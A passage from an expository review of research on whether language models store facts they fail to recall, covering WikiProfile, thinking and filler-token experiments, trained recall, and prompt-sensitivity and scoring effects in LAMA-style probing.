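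In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied the question in larger models trained on real text. They used OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, and counted how often particular names appeared in that data. Another model wrote four-option multiple-choice questions from the training passages, and OLMo 2 answered each question 11 times.

| Model size | Frequent names | Names that appeared once | Names that appeared once, with five example questions in the prompt |
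|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 86.5% | 53.6% | 63.3% |
| 13 billion | 87.7% | 60.9% | 64.3% |
| 32 billion | 92.2% | 68.2% | 67.7% |

On questions about names that appeared only once in the training data, even the smallest model did much better than the 25% expected from random guessing. A stricter baseline is its score of about 33% on questions about events after the training data ended, though those questions came from different sources and excluded any that one of the models could answer without options. A single mention probably leaves something in the weights, but these questions test whether the model can recognize the right answer among options rather than recall it unaided. The count may also miss mentions that use a different form of the name.

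Ye and colleagues argue that the models encode rare facts well but often fail to express them. They compare the average score that a probe gave to correct answers shown to the model, 84%, with how often the smallest model chose the correct option, 54%. These numbers measure different things, so the gap between them isn't the share of facts that the model knows but can't express. The probe's scores were also slightly lower for frequent names than for rare ones, even though the model answered far more questions about frequent names correctly.

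The gain from adding five example questions looks more like an effect of cues, since the examples don't contain the answers. Ye and colleagues think the examples help the model retrieve facts it has already encoded. But the same kind of prompt added 3.7 points on one set of questions about events the smallest model couldn't have seen, and 3.5 points on facts from academic texts in its training data. So some of the improvement probably comes from seeing how to answer a multiple-choice question.

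## Measuring facts that are stored but not recalled

Outsiders can't see the training text or weights of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so Calderon and colleagues designed WikiProfile to use only the models' answers. It compares a model's performance when given the Wikipedia passage that leads up to a fact with its performance when given only a short question.

### Ten tests for each fact

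WikiProfile covers 2,150 facts, each connecting two things named in a Wikipedia article, such as a band and a club. A direct question gives the one that comes first in the article and asks for the other, and a reverse question does the reverse.

| Task | Oasis example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The article up to "Oasis played their first gig on 14 August 1991 at" | Encoding |
| Contextual question | The same passage, ending in a direct question instead of the unfinished sentence | Encoding |
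| Direct question, close to the article's wording | Where did Oasis play their first gig? | Recall |
| Direct question, conversational | Where was Oasis's first show? | Recall |
| Reverse question, close to the article's wording | Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club? | Recall |
| Reverse question, conversational | Who played their first show at the Boardwalk club? | Recall |
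| Multiple-choice versions of the last four | The same questions, each with four options | Recognition |

Thirteen models attempted every task eight times with thinking switched on and eight times with it off, at a temperature of 1. That made about 4.5 million responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded each one as correct, incorrect, partly correct or "other", which covers refusals and answers that it couldn't check. If c responses to question q are correct and i are incorrect, the question's grade is

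g(q) = c / (c + i)

Partly correct and "other" responses don't count toward the grade. With three correct responses, one incorrect, two partly correct and two "other", the grade is 3/4, or 0.75. A model passes a task if its grade is above 0.5, so it needs at least five correct responses when all eight count.

Two rules turn these grades into a verdict on the fact:

- The model has encoded the fact if it passes at least one of the two context tasks.
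- The model knows the fact if it passes all four of the direct and reverse questions.

Calderon and colleagues deliberately made the rules different. They argue that a single success after a passage is enough to suggest that the weights hold the fact, whereas someone who really knows a fact can answer however the question is put. Only responses without thinking count towards encoding, because a model that thinks might work the answer out from other facts. For the four questions, the researchers use responses both with and without thinking, which gives five profiles. The table shows the share of facts in each profile for three of the models.

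| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking | 61.6% | 72.2% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 21.5% | 14.9% | 8.6% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 12.2% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 4.0% | 1.6% | 23.1% |

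On this measure, GPT-5 has encoded 95.3% of the facts and Gemini 3 Pro 98.1%. The facts that a model has encoded but doesn't recall directly (the second and third rows combined) come to 33.7% for GPT-5 and 25.8% for Gemini 3 Pro. (The paper's introduction gives the range as 25–33% and a later section as 26–34%.) In the Gemma 3 family, larger models stored more facts, including more that they couldn't recall. Going from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters cut encoding failures from 85% to 23% but raised recall failures from 13% to 32%.

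WikiProfile's recall failures are facts that a model gets wrong when asked a narrow question but produces when prompted with a long passage. They show that a model can store a fact and still fail a narrow question about it, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact. Because all of WikiProfile's questions are narrow, these failures don't show what a model would miss when asked a broad question such as "Tell me about the early days of Oasis."

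### Rare facts, reverse questions and rewording

Calderon and colleagues found that recall fell most when a fact was rare or a question reversed the order of the article. To test the effect of rarity, they compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth.

| Model | Encoded, popular pages | Encoded, rare pages | Directly recalled if encoded, popular pages | Directly recalled if encoded, rare pages |
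|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.4% | 90.7% | 77.8% | 52.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 94.5% | 84.7% | 63.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro directly recalled 82.5% of the popular facts it had encoded and 61.2% of the rare ones. (These figures match the paper's charts, but its text attributes Flash's figures to Pro.) Calderon and colleagues conclude that today's leading models have stored most rare facts but struggle to recall them. Researchers had usually attributed errors about rare facts to limited capacity.

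Reversing the question also lowered recall, as expected from work on the reversal curse, but this disadvantage mostly disappeared when the model chose from four options. These figures again cover encoded facts and answers given without thinking, and a model scores only if it answers both wordings of a question correctly.

| Model | Direct, open answer | Reverse, open answer | Direct, multiple choice | Reverse, multiple choice |
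|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.0% | 74.0% | 86.0% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.9% | 83.0% | 96.2% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.9% | 77.4% | 85.1% | 92.0% |

In multiple choice, nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that models store the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

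That goes further than the results require. When "Oasis" is one of the options, the model can check which band fits by using the link in the direction it learned, from Oasis to the Boardwalk. It could choose correctly without any stored link from the Boardwalk back to Oasis. The result is still good evidence that the weights hold the fact in some form and that the open reverse question doesn't retrieve it.

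The wrong options may also be easier to dismiss in reverse questions. One of the paper's examples concerns the Scottish band Love and Money, which Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again. The wrong options in the direct version include James Grant and Stuart Kerr, who were also founding members, while those in the reverse version include Friends Again, which the question rules out. One example can't show how common this is, but comparing the scores means little unless the four options are equally hard in both directions.

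Rewording the questions made no detectable difference to average scores. The researchers compared wording close to the article with conversational wording in 104 tests, covering 13 models, with and without thinking, on four pairs of questions. None of the differences was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Whether a model passed an individual fact could still depend on the wording. If a model passed 5% of facts only in the first wording and another 5% only in the second, the averages would match even though a tenth of the facts depended on wording.

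### One pass out of two against four out of four

It is easier to pass at least one of two tests than to pass all of four, whatever the tests measure. Suppose a model has an 85% chance of passing each task, whether or not it sees the passage, and that passing one has no bearing on the others. Then

P(encoded) = 1 − 0.15² ≈ 0.98

P(known) = 0.85⁴ ≈ 0.52

By construction, the passage gave this model no help at all. WikiProfile would still classify 98% of the facts as encoded and only 52% as known, which would look like a serious recall problem.

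The same arithmetic can turn a single difference in difficulty into the popularity result, a small gap in encoding and a large gap in recall. If the pass rate per task were 92% for popular facts and 80% for rare ones, the model would encode 99.4% of the popular facts and 96.0% of the rare ones, but recall only 71.6% and 41.0%. The lenient rule for encoding would reduce the 12-point difference in pass rate to about 3 points, while the strict rule for recall would widen it to about 31.

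Real tasks are not independent in this way, since a model that reliably recalls a fact will tend to pass all of them. They could be close to independent for facts that a model recalls only some of the time. If it gives the right answer 70% of the time in every context, it has about an 81% chance of passing each task by getting at least five of eight answers right. By sampling chance alone, it would then pass at least one context task for 96% of such facts and all four questions for 42%.

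Calderon and colleagues did vary the threshold, and one of their results counts against luck as the main explanation. Even at a threshold of 0.99, where every response that counts must be correct, the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts. A model that was right 70% of the time would almost never meet that threshold. But raising the threshold doesn't change the "any of two" and "all of four" rules, so it can't rule out that each question has its own quirks and that a model fails one of the four because of them.

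The separate scores for direct and reverse questions help here. Among the facts that GPT-5 has encoded, it passes both direct questions for 83.0%, both reverse questions for 74.0%, and all four for about 65% (61.6 divided by 95.3). From these one can work out roughly where the other 35% fail:

| GPT-5, without thinking | Share of encoded facts |
|---|---|
| Passes both direct and both reverse questions | 65% |
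| Fails only in the reverse direction | 18% |
| Fails only in the direct direction | 9% |
| Fails in both directions | 8% |

GPT-5 can answer both wordings in one direction or the other for over three-quarters of the encoded facts that the strict rule counts as not recalled. About half the failures involve reverse questions alone, which agrees with the 40–50% that Calderon and colleagues report for larger models. A user who asks where Oasis played their first gig doesn't also need the model to name the band from the club. For that user, the failure rate is about 17% of encoded facts for GPT-5 and 13% for Gemini 3 Pro, half the rates under the strict rule. Even these figures may be slightly high, since the model must answer two wordings correctly and the user asks only one.

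A fairer comparison would use one test on each side, the contextual question and the direct question. The contextual question is nearly the same as the direct question with a passage in front of it, so the difference between their pass rates would measure the effect of the passage without including the effect of "any" versus "all".

### Whether the passage gives the answer away

The opening of the Oasis article mentions Manchester, which could help a model either recall the venue or guess it. Naming the city in a question could do the same. If models often guessed correctly from the passage, WikiProfile would overstate how much they had encoded and count some missing facts as recall failures.

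Calderon and colleagues tried to keep such facts out. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro build the benchmark and instructed it to choose answers that the preceding text did not make obvious. Their example of a bad choice was "South Africa" after "Airlink is based in Johannesburg", since a reader could supply it without knowing anything about Airlink. They used further prompts to have Gemini check that only one answer fitted, once with the answer visible and once without, and that finding it took specific knowledge. Of 33,709 candidates, 12,031 (about 36%) passed these checks.

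The filters depend on one model's classifications of what is hard to guess, and some of the examples in its instructions are debatable. One passage that is marked as acceptable describes the Panathenaic Stadium in Athens and ends just before naming the event whose ceremonies it hosted, the first modern Olympics. A model that has stored the fact that those Games took place in Athens could probably complete the passage without having stored anything about the stadium.

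Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model in the study, was given the same passages and passed a context task for only 14.3% of the facts, which suggests that most of the answers aren't obvious from the text alone. But GPT-5 could guess a higher share, because a stronger model has learned more about Manchester's clubs. Testing GPT-5 on similar passages about events after its training data ended would give a better estimate of how much it can guess.

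Faulty questions have the opposite effect and make recall look too low, since one bad question out of four is enough to make a fact count as unknown. The researchers manually checked 237 facts where four leading models all failed the same question and removed 43. In a further sample of 50 facts where three of the four models were wrong, they found three more errors. They also had GPT-5 grade 4,160 of the responses, and it agreed with Gemini's grades 98.2% of the time. Errors on this scale might explain a percentage point or two of the 17% failure rate, but not most of it.

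### When thinking recovers a fact

WikiProfile's strongest evidence for recall failure is its comparison of the same questions, under the same rule, with and without thinking. Thinking raises GPT-5's score on encoded facts from 83% to 95% for direct questions and from 74% to 93% for reverse ones. The only change is that the model may write before it answers, so the information that helped must have come from its weights.

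It also helps most where direct recall is weakest. Gemini 3 Pro gains 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones, which narrows the gap between them from 21 points to 12.5.

Thinking recovered 64% of the encoded facts that GPT-5 did not recall directly, 58% for Gemini 3 Pro and at least 40% for every model trained to think. It helped far less with facts that the model had not encoded. The shorter account by Calderon and colleagues gives a range of 5–15% for these, but the rates calculated from the profile figures are about 17% for GPT-5 and 19% for GPT-5 mini, so the paper's "5–20%" is safer. The GPT-5 rate is based on only about 100 facts.

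Calderon and colleagues infer that thinking mainly helps models recall facts they have stored. They concede that the contrast between encoded and unencoded facts could also arise if models were inferring answers, since a model that lacks a fact will often lack the related facts it would need to infer it. Starting points also affect the contrast, because an encoded fact that passes three of the four questions needs only one more pass to count as recovered, while an unencoded fact may need four. Because every fact gets a second attempt, some near misses will also count as recovered by luck, just as some facts that a model knew without thinking no longer count as known when thinking is on.

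A model might also do better with thinking only because its answers vary more, which could make it right occasionally but not consistently. To test this, the researchers used each question's score out of eight to estimate the chance of reaching a given score with eight new answers. For example, a model that got two out of eight right has a 90% chance of getting at least one right next time, but almost no chance of getting seven.

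In six of the models trained to think, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, thinking raised both the number of questions they answered correctly at least once and the number they answered correctly consistently. The three larger Gemma 3 models don't have this training and were instead instructed to think step by step. They answered more questions correctly at least once, but fewer consistently. For Gemma, thinking mostly made the answers more varied, and a user who saw one improved answer could easily mistake that variety for recall.

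### Cues that the model writes for itself

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at what the extra text does. Gekhman also worked on WikiProfile, so the two studies are not fully independent. The study tested three models whose thinking can be switched on and off without changing the weights: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. The models answered 1,000 difficult factual questions from SimpleQA-Verified and 1,000 questions from EntityQuestions, whose questions are simple templates filled with different names.

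The researchers measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If n samples for a question include c correct ones, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The score for a model is the average over all questions. With two correct answers among 100 samples, pass@1 is 2%, pass@10 is 19% and pass@50 is 75%, so the measure picks up answers that a model can produce but rarely does.

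Thinking raised pass@k for all three models on both sets of questions, at every k up to 100. The advantage often grew with k, and thinking nearly doubled Qwen's score on SimpleQA-Verified at some values of k. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that thinking brings out answers that are otherwise "effectively unreachable". If it had only made already likely answers more likely, the scores with and without thinking should have converged as k grew.

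When k is high, however, a model can succeed by guessing. If a question asks for a year and the model picks at random from 50 plausible years, it has an 87% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 100 tries. If thinking made the model spread its guesses more widely, pass@100 would rise without any recall. Guessing is less likely to succeed on EntityQuestions, since the researchers picked types of question with many possible answers. The improvement also appears at k = 1, where variety alone wouldn't be expected to help.

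Multi-step reasoning doesn't seem to explain the gains either. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one fact, and thinking helped with these at least as clearly as with the more complex ones. There were too few complex questions to rule out a modest difference.

#### Filler text

To separate the effect of writing more from the effect of what the model writes, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, and had the model answer as if this were its own thinking. The table compares the resulting single-attempt accuracy with the figures for ordinary thinking, which come from another part of the study.

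| Text before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| None (thinking off) | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Repeated filler | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary thinking | 27.9% | 56.9% |

Filler improved accuracy by 6 to 10 points, although it contains no information about the question. If the rows are comparable, that is more than three-quarters of the improvement from real thinking. Even meaningless tokens pass through all the network's layers, which gives the model more computation before it answers.

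To test whether the model simply works better in thinking mode because it had more training in that mode, the researchers included "Let me think." only once. The longer filler did better. On SimpleQA-Verified, performance rose until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens and then fell, and it never quite matched real thinking.

When asked what year the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 2019 without thinking and 2018, the correct year, with thinking. Its thinking only restated the question and planned a web search it couldn't run. Long filler also produced 2018, but a single "Let me think." produced a wrong answer. A one-year difference in one example could be luck, but it fits the wider pattern.

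Prompt comparisons therefore also need to control for length. If a user adds three sentences of background to a question and the answer improves, the background may have acted as a cue, or it may have helped partly because it made the prompt longer. Replacing the background with irrelevant text of the same length would help to separate these explanations. However, Gekhman and colleagues put their filler where the model's thinking goes, and filler in the user's question might not work as well.

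#### Recalled facts

The content of the thinking also matters. The researchers had a language model list the facts in each stretch of Gemini's thinking, leaving out any that only restated the question. They then removed statements that gave the correct answer or the answer Gemini later chose. Gemini did clearly better with this list, either in place of its thinking or in the prompt with thinking off, than with filler of about the same length. A short list in the prompt recovered most of the improvement in pass@k from full thinking, and on EntityQuestions a list in place of thinking matched full thinking with far less text.

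With thinking off, Gemini wrongly named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking on, it listed all ten kings in order. The researchers deleted the statement naming the tenth king from this thinking and gave Gemini the rest with thinking off. It then correctly answered Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. When they gave it filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

A list of nine kings is a cue in the sense of the access reading. It turns an isolated question into the end of a familiar sequence, much as WikiProfile's passages do. It could also help by ruling out nine names.

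The researchers removed a statement only if it linked the answer to the question, because a model may mention a name in passing without having settled on it. Some of the lists may therefore have included the right name among others, and the model would then only have had to recognise it. This weakens the case that the related facts helped the model recall the answer, but not the claim that the answer came from its weights. Gemini wrote all the facts on the list itself, so they couldn't leak an answer that only the user knew, as a user's narrow question can.

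#### False facts

The cues a model writes for itself can be false. Gekhman and colleagues took 100 stretches of thinking per question and used Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search to check each fact separately. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when every fact was correct and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. The difference was larger on EntityQuestions, where the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

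Hard questions probably cause both false facts and wrong answers, so these gaps exaggerate the harm from false facts. The researchers also compared thinking with and without false facts on the same question, using only questions with at least ten examples of each. They plotted each question's accuracy after thinking with false facts against its accuracy after thinking without them. The fitted line had a slope of 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions. If the line passes near the origin, a question that the model answers correctly 50% of the time without false facts would drop to about 42% or 43% with them, a much smaller loss than in the overall figures.

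Even that may be too large, because accuracy measured on ten examples is noisy, and noise on the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line even if the two kinds of thinking are equally good on average. The average difference within each question would be a more direct measure. Something else that goes wrong in a particular attempt could also cause both the false fact and the wrong answer.

Selecting attempts with better thinking raised accuracy modestly. In a simulation, keeping only the attempts that stated at least one fact raised accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 30.2%, and keeping only those whose facts were all correct raised it to 31.3%. On EntityQuestions, the corresponding figures were 56.9%, 58.4% and 59.8%. The filter for correct facts used web search, so it brought in information from outside the model.

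### Asking or training a model to recall better

If thinking helps recall, telling a model to think carefully might help further. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) added "think step-by-step" to questions for four models that already think by default. They tested factual recall with TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. For comparison, they also used MATH, a set of competition math problems.

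| Model | TriviaQA, without and with the phrase | Natural Questions, without and with | MATH, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 12.7% → 12.8% | 7.4% → 7.6% | 64.9% → 64.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 55.1% → 56.1% | 28.0% → 28.7% | 85.8% → 84.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 60.1% → 61.2% | 30.7% → 32.0% | 80.9% → 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.8% → 91.5% | 57.0% → 58.1% | 90.4% → 91.6% |

The phrase raised all eight recall scores, by an average of 0.8 points. Forcing the three open models to answer without thinking lowered their scores by an average of 6.9 points. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the models' default thinking, not from the phrase.

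Ma and Hewitt argue that training already makes models think as well as they can about mathematics, but not about facts. The results for the three smaller models fit that account, since the phrase slightly lowered their scores on MATH. But the phrase raised GPT-5.2's MATH score by a statistically significant 1.2 points, as much as it raised the model's score on either set of factual questions. The phrase may help GPT-5.2, the most capable model in the study, a little with everything.

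More specific instructions may help models recall more. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary instruction-following models on questions about hierarchies, such as systems of codes. Telling the ordinary models to work through the hierarchy, from related entries to the one they needed, substantially narrowed the gap. These instructions are a cue because they tell the model how to search but leave it to supply every entry itself. Writing them does require knowing how the facts are organised.

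Ma and Hewitt also trained GPT-OSS-20B to recall facts better. They gave it TriviaQA questions and rewarded correct answers, regardless of what it wrote before answering. Its accuracy on held-out TriviaQA questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. Accuracy also rose on datasets not used in training, from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions and from 25.5% to 27.6% on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts. The increase on SimpleQA, from 3.5% to 4.1%, was not statistically significant.

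The improvement on other sets suggests that the training made stored facts easier to recall, since practice on trivia is unlikely to have taught the model the answers to unrelated searches. The larger gain on TriviaQA may partly have other causes, such as the model learning what kind of answer the questions require. A stricter score, which requires answers to match the reference exactly, rose from 36.5% to 63.6%, and much of that increase must come from phrasing answers in the expected form.

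The trained model didn't seem to reason better. Its thinking grew from an average of 94 tokens to only 107, and when it succeeded where the original model failed, it often stated the right answer sooner. Ma and Hewitt note that it sometimes appears to guess more accurately after a brief preamble. They could not clearly describe what had improved in the text, and suggest that the right thinking for recall is whatever brings out the fact, even if it makes little sense to a reader.

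## Ruling out effects of wording and answer format

Prompt sensitivity is the change in a model's answers when the wording or format of a prompt changes but its meaning doesn't. Adding "think step-by-step" to a factual question barely changes how often models get it right, but other small changes of wording have much larger effects. A fact that appears after one of these changes can look like knowledge that the first wording failed to reach. Broad and narrow questions always differ in wording as well as scope, so any comparison between them has to allow for prompt sensitivity.

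### Fill-in-the-blank tests

Much of the early evidence comes from LAMA, a test that Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). It turns each fact into a sentence with a missing word, such as "Dante was born in ___". The model passes if it ranks the right word above all others in a fixed vocabulary. The part of LAMA that most later studies use covers 41 relations, such as place of birth and native language, with one hand-written sentence template for each. BERT-base, the smaller standard BERT model, got 31.1% of these facts right.

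In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) argued that such scores are only a lower bound, because BERT may have learned a fact from text worded quite differently from the test sentence. They collected other wordings from Wikipedia sentences that mention both halves of a fact, and made more by translating sentences into German and back. For each relation, they then chose the wording that worked best on a separate set of facts. This raised BERT-base's score to 34.1% and BERT-large's from 32.3% to 39.4%. Combining several wordings raised BERT-base's score to 39.6%.

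One of their examples shows how little may have to change inside the model. The table converts their log probabilities into percentages.

| Sentence | Microsoft (correct) | Intel |
|---|---|---|
| DirectX is developed by ___ | 11.0% | 34.6% |
| DirectX is created by ___ | 10.8% | 10.0% |
| ___ released the DirectX | 17.0% | Under 5% |

Changing "developed" to "created" changes BERT's top answer from Intel, which is wrong, to Microsoft, which is right. Microsoft's probability is almost the same in both sentences, and only Intel's falls. Someone who saw just the top answer would probably conclude that the second wording had retrieved the fact.

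Later methods used a program to choose the words. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) swapped words in and out of a prompt, keeping those that made the right answers to a set of training facts more likely. The resulting prompts can be nonsensical. For citizenship, the program put "m³ badminton pieces internationally representing" between the person's name and the blank. These prompts raised BERT-base's score to 42.2% when Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) re-ran them for *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*. Zhong and colleagues' own method, OptiPrompt, reached 48.6% by tuning the lists of numbers that the network receives in place of words.

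In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) tested ordinary paraphrases, such as "*Homeland* premiered on ___" and "*Homeland* originally aired on ___". Experts checked 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, nearly nine per relation on average. The models chose from a list of possible answers for each relation, which makes the task easier than LAMA. The table gives results for relations with only one right answer per subject.

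| Measure | BERT-large | Always giving the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right with LAMA's original wording | 48.1% | 23.1% |
| Right with at least one wording | 65.7% | 23.2% |
| Right with every wording | 29.5% | 23.1% |
| Same answer to two wordings of a question | 61.1% | 100% |

BERT-large gets 36 percentage points more facts right with at least one wording than with every wording, though no wording is meant to be narrower than the others. Some of the 65.7% it gets right with at least one wording will be lucky guesses, since it has several attempts at each fact. Consistency isn't evidence of knowledge either, because a model can be perfectly consistent by always giving the most common answer, without knowing anything about the subject (last column).

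### Prompts that favour common answers

Always giving the most common answer works fairly well on LAMA, scoring 22%. French is the right answer for 60% of the native-language questions, and Antarctica for 72% of the questions about continents. A prompt can therefore raise a model's score by making the common answers more likely, without helping it recall anything about the subject.

Adding one word can cause this. LAMA's sentence for the position a person held is "[name] has the position of ___", and one of Jiang's paraphrases adds "a" before the blank. Zhong and colleagues found that this raised the share of people whom BERT called a bishop from 9.5% to 50.9%, when the true share was 27.3%. Accuracy on the relation rose from 8.0% to 16.1%.

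To find out how well an optimised prompt could score without stored facts, they repeated the optimisation on a network with BERT's architecture but random weights. This network had never read any text, so whatever it got right must have come from the facts used to tune the prompt. No fact appeared in both the training and test sets, but the two sets shared many answers. OptiPrompt got 19.9% of the facts right on the random network and 50.8% on the trained one, both measured on a slightly smaller test set than before.

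Subtracting the random network's score from BERT's can underestimate the share of facts that BERT has stored, because BERT may also have stored some of the facts that the random network got right by favouring common answers. A prompt can also bias the trained BERT's answers even if it scores zero on the random network. AutoPrompt scored zero there, but one of its prompts made the trained BERT answer "bishop" for every person in the test.

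Zhong and colleagues also divided LAMA into easy and hard facts. A fact was easy if at least one of three models could predict it after learning only from the training facts. Two were versions of BERT with some or all of their weights randomised. The third was a simple word-counting classifier, which learned, for example, that anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA.

| Prompts for BERT-base | Easy facts | Hard facts |
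|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| Jiang's paraphrases | 47.0% | 25.6% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% |

AutoPrompt beats the hand-written prompts by 27 points on easy facts but by only 2 on hard ones. The extra "a" raised accuracy on easy facts about positions from 11.2% to 28.5% but left it at 5.1% on hard ones. OptiPrompt gains nearly 9 points on hard facts, which is better evidence of improved recall, although the hard set may contain patterns that the three models missed.

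In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) built a version of LAMA in which every answer to a relation was correct equally often. BERT-large's accuracy fell from 30.4% to 16.5%. The five answers it gave most often for each relation still made up 52% of its predictions, though the five most common correct answers now covered only 8% of the facts. Hiding the subject, as in "___ was born in ___", often left the pattern of answers much the same.

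Their comparison of prompts for people's places of work gives the clearest warning that higher accuracy may not mean better recall. Accuracy was 11.0% with "[Name] used to work in ___" and 40.3% with "[name] was born in ___". The second prompt is about birthplace, but it tends to produce answers close to the most common workplaces in LAMA.

Cao and colleagues conclude that BERT is mostly making guided guesses. That may be too strong, because making every answer equally common in the test set also brings in more obscure answers, which BERT is less likely to have stored. Even on the new set, BERT scores 16.5%, far above the roughly 1.7% it would get by always giving the single best answer for each relation.

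A user who rewrites a question until the right answer appears is optimising a prompt by hand. Testing the successful wording on new facts is a useful check, but LAMA shows that it isn't enough if the same answers are also common among those facts.

### Examples in place of a question

LAMA suits models like BERT, which can read the words on both sides of a blank. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) cautions that fill-in-the-blank tests can underestimate recall in models that generate text from left to right, as today's chatbots do. In *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, Wu, Khan and colleagues (2025) use no worded question. To test whether a model knows when Einstein was born, they give it a list such as "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein" and check whether it continues with 1879. Because the list has no verb, the choice of verb can't favour the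 right answers. They point out that "[name] is elected ___", which had done well in earlier work, implicitly rules out positions such as professor.

The model has to work out the question from the examples, so it needs quite a few. Llama2-7B continued with 2007 when Peter Grünberg's name followed one example, but gave his correct birth year, 1939, when it followed four. The researchers used 50 examples, which were enough for stable results across the models they tried.

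They then compared this method with worded prompts on 12 relations, using four open models. They scored each method on whether the right answer appeared in the model's continuation and, separately, on whether the model gave that answer a higher probability than 99 other answers to the same kind of question.

| Method | Right answer in the continuation | Right answer ranked first of 100 |
|---|---|---|
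| Worded prompts from Wikipedia and similar sources | 32% | 50% |
| Prompts written by people | 45% | 71% |
| Fifty examples, no worded question | 61% | 78% |

The examples score 16 points higher than the human prompts in the first column but only 7 points higher in the second, where the model doesn't have to produce an answer in the expected form. Much of the 16-point gap therefore seems to come from answer format. The comparison also slightly favours the examples, because the three human prompts for each relation were chosen at random, rather than being the best available.

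Examples can teach a model more than what is being asked. Cao and colleagues earlier put ten examples before LAMA's sentences, and BERT-large's accuracy rose from 30.4% to 36.2%. But among answers of the right type, such as cities, the correct one moved up the ranking for 33% of questions and down for 31%. The examples had taught BERT to answer with a city, but had not made it better at picking the right one. Fifty examples may also show which answers are common. A list of other bands' first venues, mostly in Manchester, would narrow the guess for Oasis much as naming the city does.

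False examples can also hide facts the model has stored. In a list of 200 Nobel laureates, replacing 40 entries with invented people hardly affected Mistral-7B's predictions for the real ones nearby, but giving 40 real laureates the wrong birth years made the correct years for their neighbours much less likely. The weights were the same in both cases, so the lower probabilities can't mean the model had lost the facts. Wu and colleagues also found that chat models usually scored lower than the base models they were trained from. They interpret this as a loss of latent knowledge, but chat models may just be less likely to continue a bare list.

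### Prompt sensitivity that comes from scoring

Sometimes a new wording changes only the form of the answer, but the scoring method counts it as an error. A program that looks for an exact match with "The Boardwalk" will reject "They first played at the Boardwalk in Manchester". Such errors are especially likely with broad questions, because they produce long answers. A program that checks only the first ten tokens will miss a name in the second paragraph.

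Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested how much of the measured sensitivity has this cause. They gave seven models questions from six test sets, using 12 templates that varied the instructions and answer format. The models always produced the most probable token, so random sampling couldn't explain any differences. The researchers scored the answers first with the usual automatic rules and then with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which checked whether each response meant the same thing as the correct answer.

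On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across prompt templates under the usual scoring rules, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With Gemini as the judge, the standard deviation fell to half a point, and the ranking of models became much more stable. On a set of mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as Gemini's, so the judge doesn't always need to be a language model.

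Calderon and colleagues also found stable averages when they reworded WikiProfile's questions, but individual answers can still change. Human graders checked 50 questions from each set, and for 27% of them the answer was right under some of the 12 templates and wrong under others. Even on ARC-Challenge, where Gemma-2's average barely moved, this happened for 14% of the questions.

In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in another common scoring method, which calculates the probability of each option's text and counts the most probable option as the model's choice. "The Boardwalk" and "a Manchester club called the Boardwalk" name the same place but get different scores. The researchers trained one set of models on English text and another on a Spanish translation of it, so that both saw the same facts. On easy science questions,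 the smallest English model scored 71.6% with this method and its Spanish counterpart 66.3%. When the models wrote their own answers, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%.

The researchers' remedy, ParaEval, writes up to five paraphrases of every option and gives each option the score of its most probable wording:

score(option i) = max_j log P(wording j of option i | question)

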